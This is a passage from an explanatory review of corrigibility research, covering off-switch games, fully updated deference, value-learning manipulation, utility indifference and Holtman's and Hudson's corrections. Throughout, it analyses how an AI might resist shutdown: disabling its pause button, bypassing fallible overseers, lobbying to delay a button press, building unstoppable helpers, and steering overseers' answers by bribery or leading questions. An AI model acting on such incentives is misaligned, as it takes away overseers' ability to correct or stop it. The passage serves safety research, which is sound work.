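Designers can also build the AI's objective around the people it affects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) does this in a small simulated world, following the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. A neural network earns reward for its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, which it must bring within two steps. In one case, two steps remain and the water is poisoned, so giving it to the person would harm them at once. Doing its own task would harm nobody yet, but would leave too little time to help safely. The network can still help safely only if it replaces the water now.

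The network learns to grade actions by the worst harm that may follow even if it acts well afterwards. Replacing the water gets 1, doing its own task gets 0.2 and giving the poisoned water gets 0. A veto then removes any action graded below one half if a better one exists, so no amount of reward for its own task can outweigh the harm. Balogh reports no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. When the grades ignored the future, the network again missed requests it could have met. But designers using Balogh's method must list the harms in advance, which AUP was meant to spare them.

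Heitzig and Potham avoid such a list by having the AI increase people's ability to reach any goal they might have. They cite earlier assistants, by Du and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues, that increase how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts the goals a person can reach:

power of one person = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

Here C₁ is the chance that the person would reach the first goal if they pursued it, C₂ the chance for the second, and so on, each discounted for delay. The robot estimates these chances from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Squaring these chances gives reliable options more weight than doubtful ones.

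If the wire robot's two products are the only possible goals and its owners are sure to get whichever they choose, their power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot locks itself into making paperclips, their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the owners have to work by hand and succeed four times in five, their power is log₂(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 0.36 bits.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that favours those with least:

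combined power = −log₂(2^(−power of person 1) + 2^(−power of person 2) + …)

Two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the combined power is negative, however much the other gains. The robot therefore can't make up for taking away one person's last choice by giving the other more.

Individual goals have no such protection. If the robot made staples impossible but springs and fish hooks possible, its owners would have three options instead of two, and their power would rise from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The robot would count this as an improvement even if the owners wanted only staples. It would violate non-obstruction if staples were among the goals in the set.

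Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of the objective in a gridworld. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without the robot guessing the person's goal. But opening the door helped with many goals and harmed none, so the test didn't involve a conflict between options.

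The 2026 paper is theoretical. One of its results is that the robot would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Their discounted chance of getting what they meant is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot would therefore ask once. It would also limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a very long menu.

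A robot that tries to preserve people's options may also resist shutdown, for their sake. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if people would press it too often or if they can do much more with the robot than without it. A robot that makes itself more useful without making its owners more capable on their own therefore gains a reason to disable its pause button. By Carey and Everitt's standard, it would no longer be obedient. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might one day start acting at random or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

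Heitzig and Potham list other side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to cooperate less well. Its research might produce findings that only it can understand, so that its own power grows faster than people's. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since the robot causes them only when people's measured power rises. But they expect the measure to miss important aspects of power, which weakens this defence. Their robot therefore favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

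They also suggest a compromise between this robot and one that learns what its owners want. The robot would weight each goal by the probability that its owners have it, and update the weights as it watched them. Once it was 99% sure that its owners wanted paperclips, it would give very little weight to their ability to get staples.

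## What happens once the AI is confident of its goal?

As an AI becomes surer of its goal, it has less reason to keep other options open. The wire robot, for example, bends the whole coil once it is more than 90% sure that its owners want paperclips. The robot's reason to let its owners stop it can disappear in the same way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known argument that an unsure AI would accept shutdown, and it also shows how confidence changes the AI's incentives.

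### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximize U, and it has three choices. It can act without consulting the person, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

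A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0 in each case, and on average

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

This is never lower than E[U], the value of acting at once, and never lower than 0, the value of switching off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Average |
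|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting yields 4 more than acting on average, because it avoids a loss of 10 in four cases out of ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly best whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

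This goes further than the delayed specification game, in which nobody can switch the AI off. Here the robot accepts shutdown because the person's decision shows whether the action was good. If lightning disabled the robot 40% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would act instead.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the robot learns the action is worth +10, and that the person wrongly stops good actions 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 9.5 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the person.

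The robot can stop deferring before it is certain. Suppose the person also wrongly allows bad actions 5% of the time, and let q be the robot's probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −10. Acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 0.5, so acting is better once q passes 0.95. With equal stakes, the robot stops deferring when its own judgement becomes more reliable than the person's.

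Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. The second term is the loss from waiting if the person overruled the robot at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The second term remains as long as the person sometimes makes mistakes, so a robot that has learned enough prefers not to wait.

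People sometimes want an AI that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers could keep the robot unsure to preserve its incentive to wait, but this makes it less useful. In a version where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the signal justifies. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

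### Fully updated deference

An AI that has learned all it can about its goal has no further reason to defer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about the problem between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

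The wire robot illustrates the dispute. If its owners are equally likely to need paperclips or staples, it could split the coil and make 5 units of each, giving them 5 units of what they need. If it instead let them switch it off, they could make 6 units of the right product by hand. Shutdown is therefore better than splitting the coil, and its advantage grows with the number of candidate goals. With ten equally likely products, splitting the coil would give the owners 1 useful unit, while working by hand would still give them 6.

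Yudkowsky argues that the robot would do better to refuse to be switched off, find out which product its owners need, and make 10 units of it. Uncertainty then gives the robot a reason to learn from people but no reason to let them stop it.

He adds that this can affect the robot's behavior long before it has finished learning. An AI stops gathering evidence when it no longer expects to find anything useful, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that point and protect itself now so that it will still be running then.

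Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, in which the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. In the numerical example, waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5 at the start. Disabling the switch, observing U and acting only if U is positive is worth 6. The robot would therefore give up almost 0.5 to disable its switch, even though it still assigns a 40% chance to its action being harmful.

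Defenders of assistance games first reply, as in the toddler example, that a well-informed AI with the correct goal need not defer to a person. If the robot has learned the goal correctly, bypassing the person only prevents mistakes, and the person gets 10 instead of 9.5.

Russell points out that when an AI is still learning, continuing to observe is itself an action in the game. If people might object to the AI observing, for instance because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the AI staying on. This answer works for a person who never errs, but the AI can prefer to bypass a person who does, as the comparison of 5.5 with 6 shows.

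Russell also argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. Even if they left out the exact true goal, the AI might settle on one so close to it that people would get 99.9% of the possible value. That would probably be far more than they could achieve by themselves.

Yudkowsky doubts that the error would be so small. He expects any learning rule people can now write down to settle on a goal whose pursuit would destroy everything people value. A perfect rule would produce a good AI, but if the designers had missed one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it. Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. The assistance-game reply is persuasive if the AI has learned correctly, but people want an off switch mainly in case it hasn't.

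### When the AI's model is wrong

If an AI gives a possible goal zero probability, nothing it observes can raise that probability. Suppose a robot's owners want springs, but the robot considers only paperclips and staples. When it starts making paperclips, its owners try to switch it off, and the robot takes this as evidence that they want staples. If they object to the staples too, it can only conclude that they made a mistake at least once.

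The AI in Soares and colleagues' example, which drugs people to satisfy them, has the same fault. People's protests can affect which drug it chooses, but it can't treat them as evidence against drugging people.

The AI may be unable to reach a goal even if that goal is on its list. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes the person wants. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape needs the next block at the side. The other needs a block at the side and a block on top, in either order.

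The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so someone who wanted the second shape would have made this move half the time. The move therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot started out more than two thirds sure of the second shape, it still thinks the second shape is more likely and completes it with a block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the same wrong shape with a block at the side, so no move by the person can prevent the mistake.

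In the paper's remedy, the robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would then place a block on top to make that clear, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape, whatever it believed before. But this can't help if the person wants a shape that isn't on the robot's list.

The reward function can also contain a bug even when the candidate goals are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a sign error. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is the earlier name for assistance games.) The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the AI's code has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the AI believes the risky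 action is worth either 2 or 54.

Both figures are above 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. The person then asks it to shut down. In the AI's model, nobody has a good reason to ask this, so it treats the request as a random mistake and carries on. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the AI has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

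If the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown requests, the person can ask for the safe action first and then for shutdown. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down before it does any damage, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal in a way that leaves nobody able to press the shutdown button, it does so, and the expected value is negative again.

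The off-switch theorems don't cover Carey's case because they assume that the AI's beliefs about the goal are correct. Carey argues that designers need a shutdown mechanism that relies on as little of the AI as possible, ideally a small module that engineers can verify separately.

An AI could instead check its own model before relying on it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the AI follows orders for a set period and tests whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the AI defers permanently. Carey's counterexample is an AI whose model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person always orders the good one, so the AI's predictions look perfect and it passes the test. Once it starts choosing for itself, it performs the bad action every time.

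### Steering what it learns

An AI that acts while it learns may also influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an AI that thinks its goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which goal is right. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 1.5 at even odds.

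| How the AI values asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer is possible, and it judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either answer is possible, and it judges its later actions by the values it will then have | 2 | 1.5 |
| It knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| It knows that the answer will be "death" | 3 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the AI avoids asking because it judges its future cake-baking self by a standard that still gives half its weight to deaths. Armstrong's first condition is therefore that an AI must judge its future actions by its future values. The AI in the second row meets this condition, so it asks.

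This condition isn't enough if the AI can predict the answer. An AI that expects to hear "cake" prefers not to ask, because it then stays at even odds. An AI that expects to hear "death" would sacrifice something to get that answer, because three deaths would then count as 3. In both cases, it favours the goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong lists ways a capable AI could get the answer it wants, such as asking someone who is tired, using leading questions, bribing people or taking over the communication channel.

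His second condition, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, rules out predictable changes of this kind. For every goal u and every action a,

average probability of u after action a = probability of u now

The AI may expect to learn something, but it can't know in advance which way its beliefs will change. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that "cake" is correct.

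The second condition still leaves a loophole. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the right option, and the AI can make three of one or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easy. It will find out before it acts, then make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. If someone offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one, it would rather not hear it, because it would then make one of the hard thing, worth 1. Hearing this would leave cake and death equally likely, so the second condition holds. Armstrong's final condition therefore requires the same equality given any fact, such as "cake is easy".

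In the off-switch game, U is fixed before the robot does anything, so a robot with a correct model can't gain by steering what it learns. The danger arises when an AI treats whatever people eventually tell it as the correct goal, because it can influence what they say. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an AI that meets his final condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. An AI that met it wouldn't steer what it learns, but it would still stop deferring to people once it had learned enough.

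*Maximal lotteries for value learning* proposes a different decision rule. The robot imagines competing with another robot and chooses a policy that no rival would beat more often than not, judged by what the person wants. Free information about the goal can only help it win, so it never avoids asking. But the rule gives up a lot of expected value. If Ann is equally likely to want apples, bananas or oranges, the robot chooses a basket with one of each fruit over ten apples, because the basket is better two times in three. On average, the basket gives Ann one piece of the fruit she wants, while the ten apples would give her 3.3.

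This rule also does not guarantee that the robot accepts shutdown. In the post's example, Ann tries to switch the robot off because she thinks it stole her purse. The robot believes the purse is under the couch, so it stays on to help her look.

### Facts that only one side has

An AI can be sure of its goal and still lack information that people have. Clark counts a goal as settled only if the AI is also sure it can pursue that goal competently. Giving people more information doesn't always make an AI defer to them more.

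*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a situation that the person and the AI each see only part of. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

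| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person should again allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the person is rational and the AI shares their goal, in the best arrangement the AI runs code without asking half the time.

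Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always wait without loss if the person knows everything that the AI knows. If the AI knows everything that the person knows, it never needs to wait. The second result is close to fully updated deference, with a perfectly rational person. Between these extremes, more information for the person can reduce deference. Another example has three versions and two types of code:

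| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best plan is to wait with both types of code, which averages 1. If they see the whole number, always waiting averages 7/6, but the AI can raise this to 4/3 by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. Waiting then signals to the person that the code is B, so they can block it on version 1.0 and allow it on the others.

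Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. If it can report everything it sees, it can always wait without loss. But in some games, adding one possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Extra information never lowers the best average payoff the two can achieve, so in these examples the person gains from the AI's lack of deference. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a higher payoff may not be worth the loss of control. They also leave open how often such cases occur in practice. The examples show that designers can't assume an AI will defer more to a better-informed person.

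### Protecting goals whatever the evidence

Option preservation can also address the problem of fully updated deference if designers fix a wide set of goals in advance and have the AI protect its ability to pursue them, whatever it learns about which goal is the true one. AUP already works this way, since its auxiliary goals can be random and its penalty doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs about what people want. The wire robot would still cut off a fifth of its coil instead of heating all of it, even if it became certain that its owners would only ever want paperclips.

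This keeps some mistakes recoverable. If the robot is certain that its goal is to make paperclips, and it is wrong, four fifths of the wire is still left. Mistakes can be recoverable even if the true goal was never among the robot's candidates, as long as that goal depends on something that the fixed set also needs. The robot also can't weaken the protection by steering what it learns about its goal.

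The protection reduces what the AI achieves whenever the AI is right about its goal. Suppose the robot must always leave a fifth of the coil unbent. It then makes 8 units of paperclips a day instead of 10, even if its owners have asked for nothing else for years. Designers would accept this loss only if they were less confident than the robot that it had the right goal.

A compromise would let the robot learn but never let the probability of any candidate goal fall below a set floor. With two products and a break-even point of 90%, a floor below 10% would still let the robot commit the whole coil once it had enough evidence, while a floor above 10% would make it wait for an announcement every time. A floor therefore helps only if designers know roughly how much caution the task needs, and it does nothing for goals missing from the list.

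A fixed set of protected goals also doesn't restore the AI's reason to defer. An AI that leaves most of its wire unbent may still ignore its owners when they ask for staples. AUP can penalize it for disabling its off switch, but the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the AI's error about an action's value. Carey's faulty AI believes that the risky action may be worth 54 when it is actually worth −50. If it has learned that θ is 1, the penalty would have to exceed 53 to make it choose the safe action, which is worth 1. AUP imposes no penalty if the risky action doesn't affect any protected goal.

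Soares and colleagues object more broadly to penalties for bad behaviour, because an AI that still has a reason to deceive its programmers will search for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which you wouldn't fix by adding a cooling element to work against the heating coil. A penalty for lost options may be harder to get around than a list of forbidden acts, because it covers any act that affects the protected goals. But a confident AI with a wrong goal would still have a reason to look for harmful acts that don't affect the protected goals.

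The AI also needs a correct model of the world to work out how its actions affect the protected goals. If it confuses two actions, as in Carey's counterexample, it may close an option that it thinks it is keeping open. Keeping the protected goals fixed guards against wrong conclusions about what people want, but not against errors about what actions do.

Finally, designers may choose the wrong set of goals. A set wide enough to cover goals that nobody has thought of will probably include some that nobody should pursue, and the AI would keep the means to pursue those too. Yudkowsky's point about the missing line of code also applies. If the owners later want to change the set, an AI that maximizes the existing formula may have a reason to stop them.

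## How does preserving options differ from utility indifference?

An AI that preserves its options loses something when its owners switch it off, so its designers have to stop it from acting to avoid that loss. Utility indifference compensates the AI for the loss, so it has no reason to care whether its owners press the shutdown button. Armstrong proposed the idea in a technical report. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

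### Building the correction

The designers start with two utility functions. The normal utility describes the job, and the shutdown utility rewards the AI for shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues combine the two functions like this:

utility without a press = normal utility

utility after a press = shutdown utility + correction

The correction depends on what the AI does before its owners decide whether to press the button:

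correction = average normal utility given no press − average shutdown utility given a press

Suppose the wire robot expects a utility of 10 from its job if nobody presses the button and 3 from shutting down if somebody does. The correction adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the utility of shutting down, so the robot expects 3 + 7 = 10 if the button is pressed, the same as if it isn't.

The robot now has no reason to mislead its owners. If misleading them takes up 1 unit of work, the robot can expect 9 without a press. The correction falls to 6, so a press is also worth 9, whereas honest work is worth 10 however likely a press is. The robot still obeys the button. Once its owners press it, no later action can change the correction, so the robot does whatever the shutdown utility ranks highest.

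Designers can't hard-code the correction. Suppose they set it at 7, and then damp ruins three fifths of the coil. The job is now worth only 4, but a press is still worth 10, so the robot gains 6 by getting its owners to switch it off. If it instead finds a second coil, the job is worth 20 and a press is worth 10, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. The correction should have been 1 in the first case and 17 in the second, so the AI has to recalculate it as its prospects change.

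### What the AI stops caring about

Recalculating has a side effect. Suppose the robot builds a helper machine, and making the helper stop when the owners press the button takes 0.1 units of work. A helper that keeps running after a press would wreck the workshop, which has a value of −90 under the shutdown utility.

| Helper | Normal utility without a press | Shutdown utility after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
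|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on a press | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Never stops | 10 | −90 | 100 | 10 |

The robot builds the helper that never stops, because the correction fully makes up for the wrecked workshop. It would make the same choice to save 0.1 units of work, however bad the wreckage was. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the AI won't give up any normal utility, however little, to keep itself or its helpers able to shut down. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes an AI that runs drones all over the world and doesn't prepare them to land safely if doing so would slow down its normal work at all.

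Arbital attributes the fault to the minus sign in the correction. An AI that subtracts the value of a good shutdown gets a larger bonus when a good shutdown becomes impossible. One could try to avoid this by leaving future corrections out of the utility function, but then the AI disapproves of its future self for using a different correction and has a reason to interfere. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version of Armstrong's method does not make the AI neglect shutdown, but it leads the AI to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

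Here, losing an option lowers the score of a robot that preserves its options, but an indifferent robot is compensated for the lost value.

### Planning as if nobody will press the button

The indifferent AI's total utility equals its normal utility given that nobody presses the button, so before any press it acts exactly like an AI that is sure nobody will press it. The *Pedagogical Guide* compares it to a gambler who must divide $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box he gets, but the casino has promised to top up the blue box to match the red one. He should put everything in the red box, as if the toss were certain to give him that box.

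This makes bad plans look good. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But the AI can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so normal utility given no press is 10. The correction raises the utility given a press to 10 too, so the AI builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

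A small arm is harmless, but an AI that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing result so that people press the button. If people tend to switch it off when it gets what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people.

Arbital reviews several attempted repairs. In one, the AI treats the chance of a press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. This would solve the problem of the helper, because the helper that never stops scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 90 = −15 and the other scores about 8.2. But the AI could then buy a lottery ticket, resolve to press its button if the ticket loses, and count on a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested looking for an action that makes the assumed chance of a press match the real one, but such an action may not always exist. In their full proposal, the AI ignores any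 link between the press and its causes. Arbital suggests that such an AI might treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

Some ordinary learning algorithms already ignore interruptions in a similar way. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning, the method that AUP agents use, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it updates its estimates as if the agent will always get to take the best next action. A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the rewards that actually follow, so it may learn to avoid states where people interrupt it, but a small change fixes this. These results concern agents that can't rewrite themselves, so they don't show that an agent would keep its off-switch if it could remove it.

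Indifference clearly meets one of the five demands on a corrigible agent, that it shut down after a press, but fails the one about helpers and successors. The AI won't give anything up to make a press more or less likely, but the arm still violates the ban on causing a press. If a similar arm pressed the button on heads, the AI would remove it, which violates the ban on preventing a press. The AI also does its job, but as if it expected to run forever. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between the demand that the AI do its job and the one about helpers, since keeping helpers stoppable takes effort away from the job.

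### Wanting to learn and wanting to steer

Armstrong compares indifference with uncertainty about the goal in *Learning values versus indifference*. Suppose the wire robot can make 10 units of paperclips or 6 units of staples, and its owners are equally likely to ask for either. If it hears their answer before it starts, it can expect (10 + 6)/2 = 8 units. Without an answer, it makes paperclips and can expect 10/2 = 5. The answer is worth 3 units, so the robot has a reason to protect its owners' ability to give it.

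But if the robot treats their answer as settling the matter, it has the same bias as in the choice between cakes and deaths, and would give up as much as 2 units (10 − 8) to make sure they answer "paperclips".

An indifferent robot starts out making paperclips and expects a utility of 10. If its owners switch it to making staples, it gets 6 from the staples and 4 in compensation.

| What the robot would give up | Uncertain robot | Indifferent robot |
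|---|---|---|
| To hear the answer | up to 3 | 0 |
| To make sure the answer is "paperclips" | up to 2 | 0 |

Armstrong looked for a compromise that would remove the second incentive and keep the first. He considered a compensating reward that would make the two goals worth the same. The wire robot would get 4 extra units whenever staples turned out to be the goal, whether or not it had made any. It would then get 10 units after hearing either answer. Without an answer, it would average 5 + 2 = 7 by making paperclips, so hearing the answer would still be worth 3.

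The numbers work, but Armstrong wrote that the approach seemed to have many problems and that he couldn't get it to work. One reader attributed this to the agent caring about its future expected utility, which depends on its situation. A fixed bonus of 4 balances the goals only until circumstances change. If the robot's staple cutter breaks and it can make only 2 units of staples, it again prefers "paperclips" and has a reason to steer toward that answer. If the bonus instead rises to 8 to restore the balance, the robot has no reason to look after the cutter.

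Each approach could still fix a problem in the other. Switching off the wire robot lowers its attainable utility by a total of 20 units across its two goals, and a correction of 20 would remove its reason to resist. This correction should apply only to shutdown, because if it also covered a change from paperclips to staples, the robot would have no reason to leave any wire unbent. A penalty for losing the ability to shut down well would give an indifferent AI a reason to build helpers that stop. The designers would have to put this penalty in the normal utility, because the correction cancels anything they put in the shutdown utility.

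### Holtman's correction layer

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, builds something close to this second repair. His test world is a car factory that runs for 25 steps. The agent gets 2 points for each new petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the owners press a button, each new petrol car gets it −2 points. If the agent doesn't lobby them, the owners press the button at the end of step 6. But the agent can make 9 cars in a step instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby them to press it earlier or later.

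Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press as soon as it has any power to do so. If each act of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the button is never pressed. A fixed reward can prevent the lobbying, but only if it is exactly right. In one test, the agent didn't lobby if an electric car was worth 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

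Holtman's agent calculates the correction at the moment of the press and receives it once:

correction = attainable utility under the normal reward − attainable utility under the shutdown reward

Both terms start from the situation at that moment, without assuming that nobody pressed the button. This removes the benefit of building the arm. After tails, the value is 0 whether or not the button is pressed, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. In the factory, the corrected agent never lobbied, even when one act could move the press by five steps.

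Holtman also argues that the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour comes partly from the model that Soares and colleagues used, in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function. He stores the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can rewrite it, and proves that the agent then has a reason to protect the shutdown part. Suppose an intact shutdown goal would be worth 3 after a button press, but a corrupted one would lead to actions worth −5 by the original standard. The correction adds 10 and subtracts 3 in both cases, because it is calculated for an intact goal. The robot therefore gets −5 + 10 − 3 = 2 with the corrupted goal, instead of 3 + 10 − 3 = 10 with the intact one.

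Utility indifference protects the shutdown goal but not the means of achieving it. If the agent loses a tool that it needs for a good shutdown, the correction falls along with the result, so the agent loses no utility. In one simulation, a process was going to destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by making one fewer car. It didn't, and soon after the button was pressed it had nothing useful to do.

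Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 whenever attainable utility under the shutdown reward falls below 5. The penalty preserves options for a single goal, and Holtman puts it in the normal reward, where the correction can't cancel it. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car. It also chose a stoppable assistant for a second petrol-car line over an equally cheap one that never stops.

The penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. An assistant that makes petrol engines adds no finished cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman still expects advanced agents to build stoppable assistants, because an agent that is unsure which subgoals it will need later can do more with assistants it can stop and redirect. For these cases, he relies on the argument for preserving options.

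The corrected agent still plans as if nobody will press the button. It stopped work at step 6 to build a better petrol-car line that it never used. It also did not invest in doubling its electric-car output, although it would make electric cars for the rest of its life.

The correction also doesn't discourage the agent from touching the button. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised output by 1% in that step, and left it alone when doing so lowered output by 1%. Designers therefore have to make the button hard to reach. Holtman suggests that the agent keep its normal goal only while it receives signed messages from a control centre, which people can stop sending.

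Subtracting the second term of the correction caused another problem. That term is calculated for a hypothetical agent that has only the shutdown reward installed. When Holtman let his agent build a device that would detect such an agent and sabotage its electric-car production, it built the device. The real agent never triggers the device, but the hypothetical one does, so the subtracted value falls and the bonus rises. The agent then lobbied for an early button press to collect the bonus sooner. Holtman's improved correction removes this incentive by calculating the second term for an agent that still has its actual reward function.

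Holtman says that his agents meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues, as well as a sixth about keeping the means of shutdown working. His proofs assume that the agent can always keep its reward function intact. An outsider could get the agent to delete its own correction by offering it six extra petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the outsider would have to offer about 5,000 cars, but the penalty would also make the agent give in to flimsy threats against its reward function. Holtman adds that an agent can meet all six demands and still lobby for other reasons.

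### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* drops the subtraction. Hudson objects that corrections like Holtman's work only if the model leaves out the agent itself. However, Hudson cites a companion to Holtman's longer paper, and only the longer paper treats the preservation of the reward function mathematically.

The transformation first gives the AI a free way to refuse any change to its goal. It then has no reason to spend anything on preventing people from asking. Next, the designers give it a new reward for each action:

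new reward = value of the action under the original goal if the AI refuses changes + a small bonus if it accepts them

The AI gets the first part whether or not it refuses. It also looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) and receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal.

Suppose the wire robot's job is worth 10, there is an even chance that its owners will ask it to shut down, and locking the goal panel takes 1 unit of work. With a bonus of 0.5, its choices look like this:

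| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Lock the panel and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Lock the panel and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Hudson proves that, until the first request for a change, an AI with the transformed goal does as well by the original goal as the untransformed AI. The transformed goal also lets people interrupt an action halfway. The proof assumes that an action has the same results whatever the goal of the AI that takes it. As with Holtman's button, the transformed goal does not discourage the AI from preventing requests when doing so sacrifices nothing.

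Hudson adds a penalty for creating helpers or successors that resist correction. The designers need a list of the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work. The AI also has no reason to prepare for its next goal, because it values every action as if its present goal will last. A wire robot with a transformed goal accepts a change to staples, but it may have already bent the whole coil. Hudson acknowledges that an AI can do serious damage before anyone asks for a correction, and points to AUP as one way to limit that damage.

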